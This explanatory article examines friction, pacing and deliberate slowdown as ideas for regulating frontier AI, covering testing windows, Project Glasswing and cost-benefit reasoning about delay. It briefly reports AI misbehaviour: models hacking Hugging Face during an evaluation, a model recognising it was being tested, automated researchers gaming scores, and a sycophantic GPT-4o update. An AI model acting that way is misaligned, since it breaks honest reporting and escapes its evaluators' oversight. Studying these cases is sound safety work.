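# Friction and deliberate slowdown in AI development as a regulatory idea

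## What friction means in AI regulation

Friction, in AI regulation, is any required step, cost or wait that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Examples include a test that a company must run before it releases a model, a waiting period, a cap on computing power and a permit for a data centre. The idea drew wide attention in 2026, when employees and heads of the largest AI companies publicly argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, were improving too fast for safety work to keep pace. Supporters want rules that limit progress to a rate that researchers, regulators and the public can keep up with. Opponents reply that delay postpones the benefits of AI, protects established companies and may let less careful rivals take the lead.

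Friction usually has a purpose beyond slowing things down. In *AI development and use would benefit from more 'friction'*, a letter to the *Financial Times*, Krenchel described "productive friction" as a deliberate obstacle that makes people grapple with the consequences of a choice before they make it. His extreme example was Roger Fisher's suggestion to place the US nuclear codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart, so that a president would have to kill one person by hand before killing millions. Krenchel pointed out that burying the codes under concrete would also have delayed the president, but would have taught the president nothing. Much of the disagreement over AI rules is likewise about whether a delay would produce knowledge or reflection, or would only take time.

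Krenchel's everyday example of friction is the stock market, where trading stops automatically at times of extreme volatility. The halt is meant to prevent bad trades by giving people who were selling because everyone else was selling time to find out what has happened. It works because the exchange sets the trigger in advance, so nobody has to decide to stop in the middle of a panic, and because the halt applies to every trader on the exchange at once, so nobody loses by waiting. AI development has no single exchange and no measure of danger as clear as a share price, so the example supports the principle of friction better than it supports any particular rule.

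### Bans, pauses, pacing and standards

Friction makes an action require more time, money or effort but, unlike a ban, leaves it lawful. A pause is a complete stop to some AI activity, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Friction is one way to pace, but many forms of friction don't affect the speed of development. For example, a warning screen in a chatbot changes how people use a model but doesn't affect the research behind it.

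Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, faster when security and resilience look good and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He thinks a pause is riskier, because a country that stopped might have to resume from a worse position. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. In the same exchange, Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours pacing, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. On that reading, pacing restrains an acceleration that has only begun.

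Other writers define the scope differently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the broader term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain capability development when safety requires it, which includes pauses. The line between a pause and pacing also depends on how much of the field one looks at. If a single company stops one training run for two months, it has paused that run, and the industry as a whole has slowed a little.

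A safety standard differs from all of these because it sets a condition that a system or its developer must meet, and it has no fixed connection with speed. A cap on computing power slows development but isn't a safety standard, since a dangerous model trained under the cap would be legal. A requirement to protect a model against theft is a standard, but it doesn't delay a company that already meets it. Many proposals both set a standard and slow development. For example, a mandatory test with a pass mark delays release until the developer passes. That may take a day or years, and nobody can know how long when the legislature votes.

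This is one reason the debate so often repeats itself. As Leicht complains, nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters claim benefits their mechanism would not deliver.

### Where friction can enter a model's life

Building a frontier model requires compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. During training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal parameters until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a customer's question. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure form in which a hypothetical company devotes 64% of its compute to research and development that raises capabilities, 19% to serving customers, and most of the rest to safeguards,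 other research and idle machines. A rule could sharply cut the work that produces the next model while leaving the service for paying customers unchanged, or even expanding it. In the second version of the example, capability research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%.

Companies use inference to serve customers, but they can also use it to develop their next model, by having current models write code and run experiments. A rule that counted only the compute in training runs would miss this automated AI research.

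Governments can add friction before training starts. They could cap the compute for a training run, require notice of it, or ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Acting this early has the advantage that the dangerous capability does not yet exist, but nobody knows much about the model either, so the developer has to argue from predictions and earlier systems.

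The next stage is testing, where a rule can require particular evaluations, outside auditors or a minimum period of study. By this stage there is a model to examine, but it can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about public release doesn't govern how safely a company conducts its tests.

Such a rule also does not cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its public release. This stage matters most to people who worry about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, observed that no US law explicitly prohibits a company from letting such a loop run indefinitely. The obvious friction here is a wait between finishing a model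 and using it to develop the next one.

At release, a regulator can require the developer to delay opening the model to customers, or to open it in stages, beginning with a small group. After release, friction applies to users through identity checks, usage limits or confirmation steps. All of these measures assume that the developer still runs the model on its own machines. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can run a copy and no one can recall it, so the last dependable point for adding friction is before publication.

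### Kinds of friction

Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing: input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Friction that acts on users and friction that works through permits fall outside his scheme because neither directly targets the pace of frontier development.

| Kind | What the rule does | Example | Effect on capability growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input limit | Caps the resources, chiefly compute, that may go into making models more capable | A ceiling on the share of compute for capability research | Slows it directly |
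| Safety gate | Requires a developer to pass a check before the next step | A safety case before further training | Depends on which step the gate guards |
| Speed limit | Caps how much capability may grow in a given period | A maximum yearly gain on an agreed scale | Slows it directly, if someone can measure it |
| User friction | Adds a step for people who use AI | A confirmation before an AI agent spends money | Little or none |
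| Permit friction | Requires approval to build or power facilities | A planning permit for a data centre | Slows it as a side effect |

Each type of pacing requires the regulator to measure something different. For an input limit, the regulator counts chips and the hours they run, which is the easiest of these tasks. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and a laboratory that finds a more efficient method gets more capability from the same amount of compute. A safety gate needs a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. The gate does little if the test is too easy and amounts to a pause if nobody can pass it.

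A speed limit needs a scale of capability, and companies have only begun to suggest one. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a metric that could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model, but it may not track the abilities that worry people, such as hacking. A simpler speed limit sets a minimum wait between generations of models. This restricts how many generations a company can produce in a year but not how much each can improve on the last.

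People disagree about whether safety gates count as pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the representative case of pacing. It excludes rules under which companies keep building but hold new models back for testing, because such rules do not slow the growth of capability. This distinction is mostly sound, and it can be applied to Leicht's types: a gate before further training is pacing, while a gate before release mainly changes when the public gets the model. But even a release gate may slow research a little by delaying the revenue that pays for it.

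Friction for users and friction through permits get less attention in the debate about frontier AI, though people encounter them more often. App designers have long added small obstacles to make users think. Krenchel mentions investment apps that build in a pause before a purchase. Permits are unusual because they can slow AI development without anyone judging whether the models are safe. An authority that takes two years to approve a data centre may be considering water, noise or the electricity grid.

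### How the idea developed

For years the AI safety community mostly declined to discuss slowing down. Grace (2022) tried to change that in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She said she had no strong view on whether anyone should take a particular measure, but argued that the first guess about slowing some AI research should be "probably" and that people had dismissed such measures as a class without much thought. She defined slowing down broadly, to include slower progress in general (if funding fell, for example), shifting effort from riskier to less risky work, and halting categories of work until researchers could be confident they were safe.

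She argued that technology does not advance along a fixed path, and listed valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then wrote guidelines for it. Her list rests partly on her own guesses about economic value, and it shows that restraint happens but not that it is wise. One of her cases suggests that restraint can do harm. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

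Grace suspected that people in the field treated any obstacle short of a total one as worthless. They counted a stall that could not last forever as no delay at all, and dismissed a regulation if it would miss some dangerous projects. She answered that real obstacles have finite sizes and finite effects. Anyone who accepts that has to ask how much delay a given hurdle would cause and what its drawbacks would be.

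A public letter in 2023 called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, but the companies carried on. By the summer of 2026, some of the pressure came from inside the companies. The AI Daily Brief reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including co-founders, chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. They wanted "the option to buy time" in case society needed it to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely (quoted in Reece, 2026). As thezvi stressed, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, whereas advocates of a pause wanted capability development to stop at once.

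Hammond argued that, until recently, human frictions created automatic buffers of several months between one model and the next, which gave researchers time to probe the new system and society time to adapt. If AI takes over the research, those buffers vanish, so he proposed that companies and governments create artificial ones. He expected full automation to produce in a day a gain that had taken three to six months. That estimate is an extrapolation and may be far too high, but his argument still holds if a large part of the speedup occurs.

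Critics of the letter suspected regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to regulate, and accused the signatories of virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also asked why an industry should petition Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief agreed that all these criticisms had merit. Hammond responded to the last one by saying that the companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer a general slowdown but is afraid to slow down alone.

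Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, turned the general request into a plan. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. His plan has three steps:

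- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
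- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators make it possible to check promises about speed, but they do not slow development by themselves. The slowing would come from the limits in the second step, which Amodei left for companies and governments to work out. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

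Other company heads responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's description does not meet ChinaTalk's definition of pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump refused a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the proposal. Outlook India judged, in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

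The sharpest criticism was about who was proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A related complaint was that no company had named a model it would delay.

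Anthropic partly answered that complaint on 30 November. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic chose the shorter wait for itself, so Karpf's objection to an industry that sets its own pace still applies.

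## What extra time could buy

The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, make AI safer only if somebody uses the time. Supporters of friction usually have four uses in mind. Testers can find a model's faults before the public encounters them. Safety researchers can catch up with what models can do. Defenders can repair the weaknesses that a new model would let attackers exploit. Legislatures and agencies can write rules and learn to apply them. These uses need very different amounts of time. The best evidence is about repair, because in 2026 Anthropic held back a model to allow time for repairs and published counts of what happened next.

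### Testing before release

In the simplest case, a developer delays releasing a finished model while people inside and outside the company test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The developer then fixes what they find or extends the delay. This works if testers can trigger the faults in a laboratory and have enough time and access, and the developer is willing to miss its launch date.

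The time available for testing models before release seems to have shrunk. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the seven months before its release in March 2023 testing the model and making it safer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days instead of months to test its latest models, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed those capabilities unless the newer methods could find them much faster.

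A case from 2026 suggests that more time would not always be enough. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. It describes how Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had less than two weeks with early versions. Apollo saw nothing egregious, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo needed a test that the model would not recognise, and building one takes research as well as access.

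These cases show that a legal minimum of, say, 30 days for testing would have been no burden in 2022 but a large change by 2025. They don't establish a trend, because developers have no standard way of reporting how long outside testers had, and the seven months for GPT-4 included further training as well as testing.

### Repairing weaknesses: Project Glasswing

A model that is good at hacking can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. If defenders get it first, they can search their own code, confirm which findings are real, write patches and persuade users to install them. Fewer flaws then remain by the time attackers obtain a similar model. This works only if the patches are installed before attackers catch up, and if defenders remove flaws faster than later models uncover new ones.

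Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public. It started Project Glasswing to give launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in all the leading operating systems and browsers, and expected such abilities to spread soon to people who might not use them safely. Quartz (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan among the participants. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it merged the project into a programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

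The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after about a month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher.

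Repair was much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws that Anthropic and 33 reporting organisations had found, or about 7%. One patch can close several flaws, so the share repaired may be somewhat higher.

Anthropic has published fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from a chart that The Decoder reproduced, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

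| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside security firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12% is a little unfair to the maintainers, since many of the reports were recent. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May are a better test. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them more than five months later. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, because maintainers had asked to receive many reports without prior review, and Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation.

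The delay came mostly from people's limited capacity. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design the patch. Anthropic found in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The head start therefore gave the most help to organisations that had paid engineers and controlled their own code.

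Outside observers have doubted Project Glasswing's value. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked the public to trust it, and he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard listed 629, perhaps partly because the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also noted that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

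Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. The low number could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck inferred, or that defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

### How long the head start lasted

Defenders had time only until other people could get a model of similar ability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

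AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on these tasks. The second used simulated networks and included a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on the networks as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and because they lack the active defenders of a real company. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what the open models could do.

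A lag of 4 to 7 months after Mythos Preview would have given defenders until some time between August and November 2026. This is only a rough guide, because AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat them. The Decoder reports that, in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

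Mozilla and others fixed a great deal in even a few months, so Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in concluding that open models had already made restriction pointless. But at the pace of 2026, a window of 4 to 7 months was too short for volunteer maintainers to work through the reports. Another month or two would not have helped much, but more reviewers and paid maintainers would have.

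Defenders can also use the same months to reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic looked for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. After one such report, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, made about 20% of its code inaccessible to users who have not logged in. A change like that keeps those users from exploiting any undiscovered flaws in that code, so it is more suitable than fixing flaws one by one when time is short.

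Glasswing is better evidence for staged access than for slower development. The defenders had extra time because Anthropic was ahead of everyone else, and they needed the new model to use that time. If Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview six months later, the partners would have started their search six months later too, with less of a lead if rivals had kept going.

### Safety research and the newest models

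Safety researchers could use a delay to study current models, learn to detect and correct their bad behaviour, and give developers the resulting methods before the next generation is ready. The methods may not carry over unless the next models have similar faults. Developers would also have to adopt the methods and not use the pause to prepare a larger jump in capability.

The main objection is that safety research itself may need the newest models. Some faults appear only in more capable systems, so researchers might need those systems to study them. This was part of Amodei's reason for thinking a slowdown made little sense in 2023. And if AI systems can do much of the research, holding back better ones would also slow down safety work.

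The second possibility now has some direct evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

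The team scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. It combined the scores from three to five tests so that failing any one made the total zero. It rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept one test hidden for each fault. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

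For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated team kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. But the automated researchers were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 they paid a human.

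In another trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score in a simulated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The result bears on the objection because it means that a model can help make a more capable one safer.

The study therefore supports the objection to a pause before models like Opus 4.8 existed, which would have deprived safety researchers of a useful tool. It weakens the objection to a pause at that level, because researchers could keep using the tool as long as the rule restricted work on new capabilities and not the running of existing models. Nobody has shown how much better a more advanced automated researcher would be, and the experiment did not compare model generations.

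Such tools also have limits. All ten faults already had tests, so the automated researchers always knew whether they were succeeding. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the central question of safety research has no such test. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do grave harm and see what it does. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence, then judge how far many pieces of that evidence support one another when they share the same assumptions.

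Human judgement of these matters is unreliable, and AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI fear that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong verdict that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the work are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen's team has already caught cheating in the easier setting, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and none led to a method that the team reported.

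If Bowkis and colleagues are right, there will again be too few people who can check the results, as there were for software flaws. That strengthens the case for delay, since automation does not remove the time needed for checking. Chen and colleagues add another reason, that harder faults may show up only after an AI system has worked for days. Each experiment would then take longer, and safety could improve more slowly than capability even with automated researchers.

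### Laws, institutions and unused time

Governments work on a longer timescale. For delay to help, officials have to learn what new models can do, legislators have to agree on a response, and an agency has to hire people who can apply it, all before the models change so much that the rule no longer fits. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and the release of ChatGPT partway through led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models. A 90-day wait would do little to help pass a law like that, but it could give an agency that already has powers and staff time to examine a new model and warn the organisations at risk.

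The think tank IFP wants the US government to prepare before any slowdown. It proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. It also proposes clearer duties for other agencies and research into ways of verifying what AI companies do. IFP argues for acting early partly because, if serious harm comes first, public anger may produce crude measures, such as a general ban on new data centres.

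Preparation also matters to the objection that extra time may go unused. A pause doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and a company that has to wait can spend the weeks on product design or on planning a larger training run. Nobody was idle during Glasswing, but by November outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of the candidate flaws. Waiting longer shortens such a backlog only if people clear it faster than new findings arrive, and Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and November.

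IFP would deal with this by giving companies incentives to move staff and compute out of automated AI research once that research passed an agreed threshold of risk. The resources would go into safety work, defences, or wider use of existing models. This is a better design than a waiting period alone because a regulator could check where the resources went, but it can't guarantee that the safety work will succeed.

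### Learning through gradual release

Some people who care about safety draw the opposite conclusion from the need to learn, and want companies to release models early and in small steps. OpenAI has long defended this approach. In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, and lets developers learn from real use while the stakes are fairly low. Real use can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, because millions of users try things the testers did not think of.

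In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company had no specific test for this before release. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week. The fault was common and easy to see, each instance usually did limited harm, and OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone. Gradual release works well for faults of this kind, including invented facts, biased answers and many ways around a model's safeguards.

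Extra time helps less when the harm is slow or hidden. If people come to depend on a chatbot over several years, the evidence will arrive after several newer models have been released. A hacker who uses a model to break into a company has good reason to hide it. Ordinary use also reveals little about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

The first clear evidence of the gravest harms could be the disaster itself. IFP points to biology, where defences against a new AI capability may take longer to build than an attack. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, so it may be too late to correct even a harm that appears early. Public release also reveals nothing about dangers that arise inside a company when a new model starts helping to build its successor.

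A model with dangerous abilities can still be released gradually if its first users are few and carefully chosen. Within about six weeks of starting Glasswing, Anthropic learned that confirming and patching flaws was harder than finding them, and began shifting its support towards repair. It could not have learned this as well by keeping the model to itself, and a public release would have been far more dangerous.

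Friction can help or hinder this kind of learning, depending on where it falls. A wait between model generations keeps the steps small and leaves time to respond to each. A long wait before release, while the company keeps developing new models, hinders learning because the public sees fewer models, each further ahead of the last, and the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else has.

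## How much delay is worth

Even a well-placed delay deprives people of whatever the next model would have done for them. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when delay is worth that loss. Their answers range from spreading AI through the economy over several decades to launching it immediately despite a serious chance of extinction. These researchers agree on much of the logic and differ mainly over how large the danger is, how quickly it shrinks with time, and how much people stand to gain.

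### Option value

An irreversible decision removes the chance to choose differently after learning more. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value."

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish an open-weight model. If the model is safe, it will bring benefits worth 100 units, but there is a 10% chance that criminals will use it to do 800 units of net harm. Publishing today has an expected value of 10 units, which is 90% of 100 minus 10% of 800. Suppose also that six months of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce a safe model's benefits to 95 units. The developer would then publish the model only if it was safe, and the expected value would rise to 85.5 units, which is 90% of 95.

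If the tests were uninformative, waiting would lower the expected value from 10 to 5.5. If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the harm to 20 units, publishing at once would be worth 88, slightly more than waiting. A long delay is therefore easier to justify for an open-weight model than for one like GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back within days.

Delay does irreversible harm too. Someone who dies while waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later, so irreversibility alone isn't a sufficient reason for delay.

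### An accounting rule

A simple rule puts both kinds of loss in one comparison. Let Δp be the fall in the chance of catastrophe that a delay would bring if everyone complied and used the time well. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe and B the benefits that the delay postpones. Delay pays when

Δp × L > B

Real delays achieve less than this. People waste a share w of the time, and a share k of the effect disappears through leakage, which means that the activity moves to people or places the rule does not reach. The condition becomes

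Δp × (1 − w) × (1 − k) × L > B

Suppose, purely for illustration, that having AI a year earlier would prevent 6 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, and that the catastrophe is human extinction. To offset those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. If leakage halves the effect, the reduction before leakage would have to be about 0.15 points.

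That second figure assumes that the delay still postpones all the benefits. If the work moves abroad, some benefits may also arrive on time, so a smaller promised reduction in risk could justify the delay. But if the work moves to careless developers, the risk may rise, and then no promised reduction, however large, would justify the delay.

Six million is about a tenth of all deaths in a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The table changes one assumption of the illustration at a time, except where it combines leakage with wasted time.

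| Assumption | Fall in risk at which a one-year delay breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| Original illustration | 0.07 points |
| Leakage halves the effect | 0.15 points |
| Leakage halves the effect and people waste half the time | 0.29 points |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths | 0.76 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.02 points |
| 100 billion future people also count | 0.006 points |
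| The catastrophe kills 100 million people | 6 points |

Counting life-years favours delay if new treatments mainly save old people, who would gain fewer years than the average victim of extinction would lose. The argument fails if AI can cure ageing, because each person who dies during the delay might then lose centuries of life.

Counting future generations makes the case for delay far stronger, and with enough of them almost any reduction in risk would justify waiting a year. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on this reasoning, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

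Delay can also add to other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might help to prevent. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others. Δp therefore has to be the net fall in total risk. Binder (2021), who modelled this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

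For smaller catastrophes, the deaths caused by a general delay quickly outnumber the lives it could save. If a year's delay leads to 6 million deaths, preventing an accident that would kill 1 million can't justify it. A rule against such accidents has to do less harm, perhaps by covering only the dangerous use or by lasting only weeks. If a 90-day wait postponed the benefits by the full 90 days, it would lead to about 1.5 million deaths in the illustration. To save as many lives, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million by 1.5 percentage points.

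The rule can also be expressed in dollars. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. By the same calculation, a delay that costs every American $1,000 is worth it if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.01 percentage points. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even with no weight on future generations. This supports spending on safety in general, but delay has to compete with other uses of the money.

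### The opportunity cost of regulation

Opponents of regulation concentrate on B. They argue that legislators neglect it because nobody can see the products that a rule prevented. Levine (2025) makes this case in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A rule's short-run cost is what officials spend administering it plus the output that companies forgo, and in the long run it also keeps new projects from starting. Levine cites forecasts that AI could raise world GDP by 2% to 10% within a few years. Because AI is useful in so many industries, a rule on the model itself can hold back all of them at once, especially if a company needs new approval whenever it alters a model or gives it a new task. Critics of drug regulators make the same argument about patients who die waiting for approval.

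Levine's main warning is Europe, whose weak technology industry he blames on cautious regulation. In 2023, American startups attracted 165% more venture capital than those in the European Union. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 were American and three were European. This comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the two economies also differ in their capital markets and in how easily a company can sell across the whole territory. The gap also predates the EU's AI law.

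Supporters of friction reply that unsafe progress destroys benefits too. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from the cures it might have produced. A smaller disaster could set the technology back for years if, as IFP fears, public anger led to crude bans. On this view, a delay gives up some benefits now for a better chance of having any later. This is a strong argument for delays that reduce the danger, but not for rules that add paperwork without making anyone safer. Levine accepts that not all regulation is bad.

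### Slow adoption when harm is irreversible

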